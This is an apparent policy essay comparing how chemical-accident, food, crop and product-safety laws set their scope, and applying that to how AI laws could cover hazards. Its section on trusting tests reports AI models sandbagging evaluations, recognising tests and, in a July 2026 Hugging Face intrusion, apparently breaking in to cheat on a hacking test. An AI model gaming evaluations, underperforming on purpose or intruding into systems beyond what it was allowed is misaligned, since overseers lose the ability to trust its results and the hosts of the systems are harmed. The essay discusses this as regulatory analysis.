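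Even if the clause did apply, it didn't prevent the explosion. EPA can issue an order under it before an accident if it finds an imminent and substantial danger, but it has to know about the danger first. The clause doesn't require companies to file the risk management plans that show EPA where listed chemicals are. It also gives depot managers little practical guidance, because it requires a facility to be "safe" without addressing details such as wooden bins.

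There is little evidence on how often EPA enforces the clause. CSB reported in 2002 that EPA had used its power to issue general duty orders only once for a reactive hazard. That count excludes other hazards and penalties imposed after accidents, so it is a poor measure of overall enforcement, but it suggests that the clause was a weak substitute for listing the chemicals in CSB's study. One reason may be that there was no industry standard for managing reactive hazards, so officials had no agreed practice to judge companies against.

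OSHA has its own general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious injury. To use it, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. The first requirement protects employers from being punished for dangers nobody knew about, but it makes the clause hardest to use on new hazards.

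### Europe's categories and the summation rule

The European Union's law on major chemical accidents is named after Seveso, an Italian town contaminated with dioxin after an accident at a nearby chemical plant in July 1976. The current version, Directive 2012/18/EU or Seveso III, has applied since June 2015. Like the American rules, it names particular substances and sets a threshold for each, but it also covers general categories, such as acutely toxic substances, flammable liquids, oxidisers and substances that react dangerously with water. A newly invented chemical can therefore come under the directive without anyone amending a list.

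Each entry has two thresholds. A site above the lower one must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. A site above the higher one must also write a detailed safety report and an internal emergency plan.

If no single substance reaches its threshold, the operator applies the summation rule. It divides the quantity of each substance by that substance's threshold and adds the results:

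q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of a substance on the site and Q is its threshold. The directive covers the site when the total reaches 1. Suppose a warehouse holds chlorine, which the directive lists by name, and a pesticide in the second category of acute toxicity.

| Stock | Quantity | Lower threshold | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 6 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 0.6 |
| Pesticide | 25 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 0.5 |
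| **Total** | | | **1.1** |

Each stock is below its own threshold, but together they bring the warehouse under the directive. With the higher thresholds of 25 and 200 tonnes, the total is only 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365, so the operator doesn't have to write a safety report. EPA's rule has no equivalent sum, so a company can hold several listed chemicals, each just below its threshold, and stay outside the rule.

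The operator makes separate calculations for health, physical and environmental hazards. A site with 50% of the threshold quantity of a toxic substance and 80% of the threshold for a flammable liquid is not covered, provided neither substance has the other's hazard. The rule adds up similar dangers but doesn't test whether two chemicals would react with each other.

Another provision, Article 3, does address some reactions. It requires operators to count dangerous substances that they could reasonably foresee being generated if a process went out of control. The dioxin at Seveso was such a substance, since an accident in the reactor produced it. The hydrogen sulfide at Whitehall might also count, but only if the amount reached a threshold measured in tonnes, and much less than that killed the driver.

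Seveso III might not have covered West Fertilizer. Thirty American tons is about 27 tonnes, and the directive's lower threshold for fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate is 1,250 tonnes if the product can pass a detonation test and 10 tonnes if it can't. Without its own entry, ammonium nitrate would fall under the general category of oxidising solids, which has a threshold of 50 tonnes. Naming the substance therefore made the law much narrower for fertiliser that can pass the test. A law can identify a hazard correctly and still not cover a dangerous site because the threshold is too high.

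### What hazard categories cost

European suppliers already do much of the work of assigning substances to categories, because a separate regulation requires them to classify and label chemicals before selling them. Seveso III reuses those classifications, just as the American inventory rules reuse OSHA's. An AI law could not yet do the same, because no comparable system classifies models by dangerous capability.

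Using another law's classifications also makes coverage less predictable. If new evidence moves a solvent into a stricter category, a warehouse that stores it may come under Seveso III although nothing in the building has changed. The summation rule can also cover too much, because it counts stocks at opposite ends of a large site together even if no single accident could involve both. A law can limit the burden by reducing the duties of sites that pose little danger. CSB reported that EPA's rule and the earlier Seveso II directive exempted operators from some requirements if they could show that even a reasonable worst case would not be catastrophic.

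Classification also depends on test data, which may be missing. European suppliers generally have to test for physical hazards such as explosiveness if they lack adequate information, but for health hazards they can usually rely on existing evidence. A toxic substance that nobody has studied could therefore be left out of its proper category. Seveso III partly deals with this by requiring operators to place certain unclassified materials, including waste, in the category they most resemble, but somebody still has to suspect that the material is dangerous.

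Companies may have the necessary test results but keep them private. One firm that CSB visited had a database of more than 60,000 reactivity tests. The companies in CSB's survey generally did not share such results because they were concerned about liability, trade secrets and misinterpretation by non-experts. CSB recommended a public database that companies would contribute to voluntarily.

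## Food and product safety law

American food law starts with a general ban on selling unsafe food, and most of the detailed rules for factories and farms came later. American chemical accident law instead relies first on lists, with a general duty as a backup. Consumer product law in Europe and the United States also backs its specific standards with broad duties. These duties can cover hazards that nobody thought to list, but they have limits, often at the edge of a regulator's jurisdiction.

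### The ban on adulterated food

Federal law prohibits selling "adulterated" food across state lines. The U.S. Code's *Adulterated food* defines a food as adulterated if it contains a poisonous or harmful substance that may make it injurious to health. A substance that nobody added counts only if there is enough of it to ordinarily make the food harmful. Potatoes, for example, are legal even though they contain a little solanine, a natural toxin. North Dakota State University lists other grounds, including rot, filth, a diseased animal and a container that could poison the contents.

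The ban can apply even to food that turns out to be clean, if someone prepared, packed or held it in insanitary conditions that may have contaminated it. In *United States v. H. B. Gregory Co*, the government prosecuted a warehouse over one lot each of corn meal, poppy seed, caraway seed and corn grits. It alleged that the corn meal contained rodent droppings, but for the other three lots it alleged only that conditions in the warehouse might have contaminated them.

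This is close to pure hazard-based coverage and, like the general duty for chemical sites, it gives managers little practical guidance.

### Hazard analysis

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most American food apart from meat and poultry. Its rule under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires each food facility to write its own list of hazards.

A company that makes peanut butter might start by identifying the hazards that it knows about or could reasonably foresee, such as *Salmonella* in raw peanuts and metal fragments from the grinder. It then judges how likely and how severe each one would be without controls. For *Salmonella* it sets a preventive control, such as roasting for a time and at a temperature that tests have shown to kill the bacteria. A worker records the temperature of every batch. If the roaster runs too cool, the company holds the batch, repairs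 the roaster, and roasts the peanuts again or destroys them. It also has to verify from time to time that the whole system works.

The list of possible hazards is open-ended, so a factory has to deal with any contaminant it can foresee in its ingredients, even if no guidance mentions it. On 23 October 2026 the FDA added a draft chapter on chemical hazards to its guidance, according to DLA Piper's *Food And Beverage News And Trends* (2026). The chapter discusses heavy metals, natural toxins, drug residues and the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS, and helps firms decide whether ordinary good practice is enough or the hazard needs its own control.

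An activity still triggers the rule, which applies to facilities that manufacture, process, pack or hold food. The duty covers far more than the short list of catastrophic harms in the state AI laws, but the firm makes the first judgment about what is dangerous, and a careless firm may leave out the most important hazard.

A separate rule for farms that grow fruit and vegetables covers only biological hazards, although FDA's *Standards for the Growing, Harvesting, Packing, and Holding of Produce* (2024) acknowledges that produce can also carry chemical and physical hazards. If lead from a field's soil gets into carrots, the ban on adulterated food still applies.

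Even for bacteria, the produce rule is incomplete. In 2013 FDA proposed a nine-month wait between spreading raw manure and harvesting. After commenters asked for more research, it dropped the number and reserved a place in the rule for a future one. National Law Review's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Risk Assessment on Untreated Biological Soil Amendments* (2026) reports that FDA released the risk assessment in March 2026, with the rulemaking still to come. In FDA's model, a 120-day wait reduced the risk from one dangerous type of *E. coli* on lettuce to below the risk from composted manure, but the risk from *Salmonella* stayed above that level.

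### The romaine outbreak of 2018

In spring 2018 people across the United States fell ill with that type of *E. coli*, called O157:H7. FDA's *Environmental Assessment of Factors Potentially Contributing to the Contamination of Romaine Lettuce* (2018) gives 210 reported illnesses in 36 states. Ninety-six people went to hospital, 27 developed haemolytic uraemic syndrome, which can cause kidney failure, and five died.

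Investigators identified the food easily. Of those who fell ill, 87% had eaten romaine lettuce in the previous week, compared with 46% of healthy people in a survey. Investigators traced the lettuce to 36 fields on 23 farms around Yuma, Arizona, and in neighbouring Imperial County, California. Shippers and processors had mixed lettuce from several farms, so investigators could trace only one batch, of whole heads sent to a prison in Alaska, to a single farm.

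The investigators reached the fields in June, after the harvest, so they had no lettuce to test. They found the outbreak strain in only one place, a 3.5-mile stretch of irrigation canal near the town of Wellton. Gerrity (2018) reports in *Memorandum to the File on the Environmental Assessment* that 17 of the 21 farms with available information had used canal water to dilute pesticides, which they sprayed onto the lettuce. A frost in February may have damaged the leaves and made them easier to contaminate. FDA concluded that the canal water was the most likely source.

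A large cattle feedlot stands beside that stretch of canal. Food Safety Magazine (2020) quotes FDA as saying the feedlot can hold more than 100,000 animals. Cattle carry O157:H7 without getting ill and shed it in their manure, so the feedlot was an obvious possible source. FDA found no evidence for any other explanation.

The evidence against the feedlot was also weak. The team found no obvious route from the pens to the water, and none of its six samples from the site contained the outbreak strain. One of the three contaminated water samples came from about a mile upstream of the feedlot, which simple runoff does not easily explain. Groundwater under the feedlot probably flows towards an unlined section of the canal further upstream, but the managers supplied soil tests suggesting very little could seep through the floors of the pens. Gerrity cautions that six samples from such a large site,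 taken after the outbreak, cannot show whether the strain had been there.

The feedlot had a Clean Water Act permit from Arizona's environment agency, lined ponds to catch runoff, and ditches and earth banks to keep the runoff out of the canal. But a discharge permit is not a food safety plan, and FDA's ordinary powers do not extend to feedlots. Food Safety Magazine (2025) reports that FDA has no authority to take microbial samples at feedlots during an outbreak, and that feedlots frequently refuse investigators entry. *Congress introduces bill to help solve foodborne outbreaks*, by the consumer campaign group CSPI, points out that a vegetable farm cannot refuse in the same way.

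Because the investigators at Wellton lacked legal authority, they depended on the goodwill of the business most likely to be blamed. Its managers cooperated, so the lack of authority does not explain why nobody found the original source.

The *Expanded Food Safety Investigation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would require feedlots to give FDA reasonable access to sample animals, plants, water and the surroundings. Legislators had introduced an earlier version by February 2020. The 2025 bill would help FDA find out where an outbreak began, but it would not give FDA the power to make a feedlot handle its manure differently.

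FDA has also written a rule to speed up tracing. Companies that handle certain foods, including leafy greens, will have to keep linked records of each batch and supply them within 24 hours of a request. National Law Review's *From Farm to Fork* (2026) explains that coverage depends on the food and what a company does with it, regardless of its type of business. FDA has moved the compliance date from January 2026 to July 2028.

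### The new farm water rule

In 2018, FDA already had a rule on irrigation water, issued in 2015, but no farm had to comply with it yet. Farms would count ordinary *E. coli*, which is mostly harmless, as a sign that faeces might be present. For water that touches growing crops, the geometric mean (an average that a few very high readings distort less) could not exceed 126 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres. A second limit of 410 guarded against occasional high readings. A farm that used untreated river or canal water would have to take at least 20 samples over two to four years, then five more each year.

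The readings from Wellton show how badly this proxy could perform. In June 2018 the three canal samples that contained the outbreak strain had ordinary *E. coli* counts of about 4, 84 and 84 per 100 millilitres, according to Gerrity's results, all below the limit of 126. In August a sample from the downstream site had a count of about 152 but did not contain the outbreak strain. The limit applied to an average over many samples, so these few readings can't show whether the canal would have passed.

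A later simulation by Havelaar and colleagues, which FDA cites, showed that the rolling 20-sample average could also take one to six years to reflect a change in the water. For highly variable water, a farm would need about 180 samples to get the precision FDA intended. Farmers also objected that they could not collect years of readings for a field leased for one season.

In May 2024 FDA replaced the numerical limits with something closer to the hazard analysis that factories do. At least once a year, a covered farm must write an assessment of its water source, how it applies the water, the crop, the weather and what happens on nearby land. FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Pre-Harvest Agricultural Water* sets out what must follow:

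- If the water is unsafe, the farm must stop using it at once and correct the problem first.
- If animals, manure or human waste on nearby land create a hazard that needs action, the farm must act promptly, and no later than the same growing season.
- For other hazards that need action, the farm has until the following year, or can test the water and act on the result.

Farms that use treated water or a public supply can be exempt from the assessment.

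This brings the neighbour's cattle into the analysis, but the duty falls on the lettuce grower. Some commenters wanted the definition of a farm's water system to take account of where the water comes under the farm's control. FDA declined, because upstream users can affect how dangerous the water is. FDA's *Adjacent and Nearby Land Use and its Impact on Produce Safety* likewise tells growers to consider conditions they cannot control. A grower can treat the water, apply it differently or wait longer before harvest, but can't order the feedlot to move a manure heap.

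FDA also estimates that the rule costs about $17.5 million a year, more than the roughly $10.3 million in annual benefits the agency could quantify, using a 3% discount rate. The agency argues that this benefit figure leaves out the value of avoided recalls, which could be considerable when the industry has to pull all romaine from shops.

Large farms have had to comply since April 2025. Small farms have had to comply since 6 April 2026, according to the New York State Department of Agriculture and Markets' *New Produce Safety Rule Requirement is Now in Effect* (2026). Very small farms have until April 2027. Routine inspections start a year after each date, and for the first two years inspectors will review only a farm's general progress. There is little evidence yet on whether farms' own assessments catch more contamination than the old tests would have.

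### Genetically modified crops: technique or trait

Whether EU law covers a new crop depends on the technique the breeder used, while in Canada it depends on whether the plant has a new trait.

The EU's Directive 2001/18/EC defines a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Anyone who wants to grow or sell one needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and must label it. The directive exempts mutagenesis, in which breeders cause mutations and select useful plants. For decades they did this by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which changes many genes at random.

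Gene editing lets a breeder change a chosen stretch of DNA without adding a gene from another species. In July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether the exemption covered such techniques, in a case brought in France by the farmers' union Confédération paysanne and others. It held that all organisms produced by mutagenesis are genetically modified, and that the exemption covers only techniques with a long record of safe use. Gene-edited plants therefore came under the full rules.

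It looks odd that a breeder who irradiates seeds and causes thousands of unknown mutations needs no authorisation under the directive, while one who changes a single known letter of DNA needs a full risk assessment. The Court distinguished them because it thought the new techniques might carry risks like those of inserting foreign genes, and could produce new varieties much faster and in greater numbers. A technique can matter even if each plant is no more dangerous, because more plants mean more chances of a mistake.

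Canada's Seeds Regulations apply to "plants with novel traits", regardless of how breeders produced them. Broadly, a plant needs an environmental assessment if it has a trait that is new to that species as grown in Canada and could affect the environment. In the 1990s Canadian officials assessed a herbicide-tolerant canola produced by chemical mutagenesis. The EU directive would have exempted it, even though herbicide tolerance can spread to weedy relatives however the crop acquired it.

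The Canadian trigger is closer to the hazard, but novelty is still a proxy for it. A trait already present in the crops farmers grow is not new, even if it causes problems. The test can also miss an unintended change that leaves the visible trait the same. A conventional breeder may need an assessment for a harmless new trait when competitors elsewhere would not, although the condition about environmental effects limits this. The breeder also has to judge first whether a trait is new. If wheat varieties already differ in how well they survive drought, it isn't obvious how much better a variety must do to count as new.

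The EU has been moving towards a mixture. In December 2025 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a regulation for plants made with new genomic techniques, to apply two years after it enters into force. Plants that conventional breeding could also have produced would fall into category 1 and be exempt from most of the rules on genetically modified organisms, although their seed would still carry a label. All other plants made with these techniques would fall into category 2 and stay under the stricter rules. The Commission's 2023 proposal limited category 1 to plants with no more than 20 genetic changes of specified kinds.

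The agreed text also excludes herbicide tolerance and the production of known insecticidal substances from category 1. This adds a Canadian-style condition, but only for plants made with the new techniques. The same herbicide tolerance would remain exempt if it were produced by soaking seeds in a mutagenic chemical. The following hypothetical wheat varieties show the differences.

| Variety | EU after the 2018 ruling | EU under the text agreed in 2025 | Canada |
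|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide tolerance from random chemical mutation | Exempt | Exempt | Covered if the trait is new and could affect the environment |
| The same tolerance from one small edit | Covered | Covered | Covered on the same condition |
| Disease resistance, already common in Canadian wheat, copied by one small edit | Covered | Freed from most of the rules | Not covered |
| An insecticidal protein from a bacterial gene | Covered | Covered | Covered if the trait is new and could affect the environment |

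Regulating by breeding technique has a great practical advantage because the breeder knows the technique from the first day, but may learn about a trait's effects only after years of field trials. Training compute has the same advantage over tests of what an AI model can do. However, outsiders can find it very hard to check which technique a breeder used, because a small genetic edit may look exactly like a natural mutation.

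American food labelling law has a similar problem. The Department of Agriculture excluded food from its definition of "bioengineered food" if tests could not detect modified genetic material in it. A highly refined ingredient, such as sugar from modified beets, could therefore go without a label. A federal court has ordered that exclusion to end on 1 January 2028, according to Wiley's *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline To Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*. The rule is about informing shoppers, not safety, but it shows that a trigger based on testing can miss cases because processing has removed the evidence.

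### The EU's safety net for products

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, requires businesses to sell only safe consumer products. Under its scope clause, if another EU law sets safety requirements for a product, the regulation applies only to the risks and aspects that the other law does not cover.

The Low Voltage Directive, for example, covers electrical equipment that runs on alternating current of 50 to 1,000 volts. That includes a mains kettle but not a 6-volt torch. If the torch's casing gets hot enough to burn a child's hand, the general regulation applies, even though legislators did not have to consider torches when they wrote it. A manufacturer must analyse a product's risks before selling it and report accidents in which it killed someone or seriously harmed their health, and authorities can order a recall.

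Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, the factors for judging safety include a product's cybersecurity features and any ability to learn or make predictions. A recital to the EU AI Act calls the regulation a "safety net" for AI systems related to products that do not count as high-risk. A bedside lamp with a built-in chatbot could be one such product. If the chatbot advised its owner to mix bleach with acid, the regulation would apply without anyone having to show that the lamp belonged to a listed use.

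But this net covers only some of the gaps between other laws. It excludes food, medicines, living plants and animals, pesticides and antiques, among other things. Most of these have their own safety laws, though antiques generally don't. The net applies only to products meant for consumers or likely to be used by them, so it would not cover a biological design tool sold only to laboratories, or a model that a company runs only for its own staff. It also protects the health and safety of consumers, which makes it a poor fit for a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, because such a chatbot may endanger other people without endangering its user.

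### Reporting a hazard in the United States

American product law puts more weight on early warning. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard". It must also report a product that breaks a safety rule or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

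Under the act, a defect is a substantial product hazard if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. Relevant factors include the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products sold and the severity of the risk. Suppose a company has sold 200,000 kettles and learns that the handles of 12 have snapped, without hurting anyone. One snapped handle might be bad luck, but 12 suggest a pattern, and boiling water can cause severe burns. The company probably has to report even if no specific standard for kettle handles exists. Under the Commission's rules, it must do so within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. If the information is unclear, it can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

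No state AI law works quite like this. The kettle company reports because of what might happen to the other 199,988 kettles, but most reporting categories in the state laws apply only after harm has occurred.

The act's weakness is its definition of a consumer product. It excludes tobacco, motor vehicles, pesticides, firearms and ammunition, aircraft, many boats, medicines, medical devices, cosmetics and food. It also excludes articles that companies do not customarily make or distribute for consumers. Other regulators cover most of the excluded products. Carmakers, for example, report defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

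Firearms have no such regulator. A company must tell the Commission if it learns that its toaster can catch fire, but it has no equivalent federal duty if it learns that its pistol can fire when dropped. The act covers this kind of danger to owners in other products, but Congress left firearms out because of the type of product they are, much as it left farm runoff out of the Clean Water Act. Software may be another gap, because the act defines a consumer product as an "article", and it's doubtful that a program sold by itself counts as one.

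### Liability after the harm

Injured people may also sue, which backs up all these duties. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new law applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

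Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product whether it runs on a device or through the cloud. To decide whether it is defective, a court considers the safety people are entitled to expect and the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. That defence now fails if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

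The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Suppose an AI system that controls a family's boiler overheats it after an update, and someone is burned. If the family presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely.

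Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't define "substantial", the test is whether the modification changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. The test has no computation threshold, so a start-up that removed the safeguards from someone else's model with a few hours of fine-tuning could meet it, even though the computation used would be far below the one-third guideline for general-purpose models.

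The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The directive does not cover pure financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, though other laws may. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have claimed under it after the July intrusion. OpenAI could also have raised the defence that it had never placed its research model on the market or put it into service.

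Even if the directive's scope were wider, a company could not lose more than its assets, which weakens its incentive to prevent larger losses. For example, if a company with €50 million in assets has a model with a 1% chance of causing €10 billion of damage, the expected damage is €100 million, but the company's own expected loss is only €0.5 million. A €5 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost the company ten times its own expected loss. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, because the insurer would charge for the risk in advance, but the directive doesn't require any.

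Lawsuits also depend on finding out what happened. A person who fell ill in 2018 could sue the restaurant that sold the salad, or the company that washed and bagged it. Neither claim would establish how *E. coli* got into the canal, and FDA never established it either, despite having its own laboratories and spending months on the work.

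## Writing an AI law that covers hazards

Food and waste laws can cover hazards directly because a laboratory can usually test for them. A technician can look for *E. coli* in canal water, or measure how much lead dissolves out of used grit. Nobody has an equally dependable test for a dangerous ability in an AI model, which complicates any attempt to write a scope clause around one. There are still at least three ways to do it, illustrated here with made-up wording:

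- **Capability trigger:** the law applies to any model that, in testing, gives a beginner expert-level help with making a biological weapon.
- **Risk threshold:** the law applies to any model that raises the yearly probability of an attack killing more than 50 people by more than 1 in 10,000.
- **General safety duty:** anyone who develops, modifies or supplies an AI model must take reasonable steps to stop it from causing serious harm.

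All three could cover the start-up that spends $40 million distilling a model that can help design a pathogen, but somebody would first have to find out what the model can do.

### Which capabilities count

The nearest thing to a capability trigger now in force is the EU AI Act's category of "high-impact capabilities". Article 51, in the European Commission's current text, calls for evaluating them with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act compares a model with the most advanced general-purpose models, whatever those are good at. A model that was mediocre at everything except nerve agents would therefore fall short, even though another could qualify by writing excellent software and translations. Heim and Koessler also read the definition as moving with the frontier, so a model could lose the status without becoming safer.

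In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation proposed something closer to hazard-based coverage. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, to write a definition in consultation with industry. The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, and officials would update it regularly. Two models with the same dangerous ability would then come under the same rules, even if one took a hundredth as much computation to train as the other.

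The think tank also wants the category to stay small, and the two aims will conflict if dangerous abilities spread to more models. If 200 models could help a beginner make a weapon, officials would have to cover all 200 or raise the standard until some no longer qualified. I think a law about hazards has to cover them all, perhaps with lighter duties for each developer.

### Testing to learn whether the law requires testing

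Suppose a law requires developers of models with dangerous biological knowledge to test them, protect their weights and report incidents. A start-up that has finished a model can find out whether the law applies only by running the kind of test the law would require.

If the start-up doesn't test its model, neither the start-up nor the regulator has evidence that the law applies. A careful developer pays specialists to test, even if its model turns out to be harmless. The trigger therefore gives developers a reason not to test, since they save that money and appear to be exempt.

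A legislature could require every developer to test its models, but then making a model would trigger the law, and the model's capability would only determine what the law required next. Government laboratories could do the testing instead, if they had the staff and could get access to the models. Or the law could use something easy to measure to decide who must test.

Hazardous waste law has an unusually good version of the last option. The contractor with the bridge grit can skip the expensive leaching test if a cheap check shows that the grit contains too little lead to fail it. Any batch that passes the check would also pass the test. Nobody has found a measurement of AI models that gives the same guarantee. A small training run makes a dangerous ability less likely but doesn't rule one out.

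### How the EU lets models in and out

The EU starts with training compute, which is easy to measure, and allows exceptions in both directions. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. A model is presumed to meet the condition if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The notification may include arguments that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

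The company therefore has the burden of proof, as it does when it asks EPA to delist a waste. It is less clear what the company has to prove. The Center for Data Innovation says it must show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, but Article 52(2) refers to whether the model presents systemic risks. A company with a very capable model and excellent safeguards would prefer the second reading, since it could try to argue that the safeguards are among the model's specific characteristics.

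The timing is also awkward, because a provider may have to notify before the model exists. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* says the deadline is early because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computation in advance. If the provider has to send its arguments with the notification, it can offer plans and results from smaller models, but no tests of the model itself. Article 52 gives providers a right to request reassessment, but only for models that the Commission has designated individually.

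The European Commission can individually designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data set, the computation used and the kinds of input and output. The Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. According to Heim and Koessler, a model is presumed under the annex to have a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

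Most of these criteria measure size or reach, and none refers to a danger such as weapons or hacking. The Commission could use them to designate the start-up's distilled model if evaluations showed it was capable enough. But the Commission could not designate a specialised virus-design tool, however dangerous, because it can designate only general-purpose models.

The act somewhat limits the risk that officials will use such an open list to designate whichever firm they dislike. The Commission must consider the criteria, publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A provider can request reassessment six months after designation if it has new, detailed and objective reasons, and again six months after a refusal. These protections are reasonable for a large company, but six months is a long time for a start-up with one product.

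Lack of staff may limit the power more than any of these rules do. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor companies, and they also have to deal with deepfakes and other matters. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the scientific panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting.

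The power to revise the trigger also matters only if someone uses it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for officials to adjust the compute threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks for capability. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that made a review of the compute threshold a priority and "de-prioritised" the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to do so and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. A number is much easier to revise than a set of criteria, so work on the criteria may well be delayed further.

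### How far to trust the tests

Heim and Koessler describe two common ways to evaluate a model's abilities. Benchmarks are standardised sets of questions, which make it easy to compare models. In red-teaming, experts probe one model in more depth for particular abilities or behaviour.

Both methods are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model gives a tester a workable plan for a cyberattack, it has that ability. If it doesn't, the tester may have worded the request badly, since small changes in wording can produce very different answers. Another team might succeed with better tools or a little fine-tuning. A later test might also give a different result, since the developer may keep improving the model.

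A company that wants a low score can also choose which tests to run, or design the model to do badly on them while keeping the underlying ability. Heim and Koessler (2024) add that a deceptive model could underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

Later experience has not removed these doubts. In 2025 developers and outside researchers reported that some leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use. This makes a reassuring result harder to trust, although a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily hide what it can do. The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 showed that a high score can also be unreliable. The models were apparently looking for a way to cheat on the hacking test, so a high score might have reflected stolen answers. The break-in was probably better evidence of hacking ability than the score.

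Under a capability trigger, a positive test result is a good reason to cover a model, and a better one than a negative result is for leaving it out. A law can account for this by making it easier for test results to bring a model under the law than to exempt it. The EU's rebuttal procedure roughly does this by putting the burden of proof on the provider.

Even a reliable positive result can come too late, because the developer gets it after at least part of the training, when someone may already have stolen an early version of the weights. Recital 111 also says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it reaches the market. Late discovery still helps if the model is on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict access, but it helps much less with an open-weight model, because users already have copies.

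### A limit on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use such thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, many regulators require operators to reduce it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

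The threshold would be useful for AI because it would describe what legislators are worried about. They could use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for hacking and for biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder for a company to estimate a risk and then decide that it was acceptable. Companies could choose whichever safeguards worked best, so the law would not tie them to today's methods.

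But nobody has all the information needed to produce the estimate. The developer knows most about the model's abilities and how people use it, but has an obvious reason to prefer a low number. Governments know more about terrorist groups and weaknesses in public defences. There are few past incidents, so the estimate would depend mostly on models of how harm might happen and on expert judgment.

One suggested safeguard against biased estimates is to ask different assessors about separate steps towards a biological attack: forming the idea, acquiring the material, producing enough of it, preparing it and releasing it. No single assessor could easily steer the total, but errors in the separate estimates multiply. Suppose each of the five assessors puts the chance of success at 10%, given that the previous steps succeeded. The chance of completing all five is then 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If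 the true figure for each step is 20%, the chance is about 1 in 3,100, and if it is 5%, about 1 in 3.2 million. These extremes differ by a factor of about 1,000, although each estimate was wrong by a factor of two, and a legal limit of 1 in 10,000 falls between them. The errors may partly cancel out, but a company or regulator could not know that in advance.

The wording of the limit also matters. If it applies separately to each kind of attack, a model could stay just below it for five kinds and carry almost five times the limit in total. American rocket regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The time period can also leave out slow harms. A 12-month limit fits a company's business cycle, but a group might take several years to develop a biological weapon.

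A threshold for added risk also needs a baseline. If the baseline includes the models that competitors are expected to release, each company can argue that its own model adds almost no risk, and all of them can use that argument to release dangerous models.

Legislators would then have to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. In one survey that the paper cites, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Some of that variation reflects different benefits and ways of dividing up the risk, but such a wide range gives an AI regulator little guidance.

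*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends that such thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A regulator would mainly use them to set capability thresholds. It would decide how much risk is tolerable, model how a capability could lead to harm, and work out what level of capability would push the risk above that limit without extra safeguards. The developer would then mainly have to test for that level of capability. This seems much better than putting the probability of harm in the scope clause, where a disputed estimate would determine whether the law applied.

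### A duty for everyone

A general safety duty would avoid most arguments about scope. It would apply regardless of the developer's size, the computation it used, the model's release date or the origin of its weights, though these could affect what the duty required. It would cover the biological tool, the distilled chatbot, and anyone who downloaded an open-weight model, removed its safeguards and passed it on.

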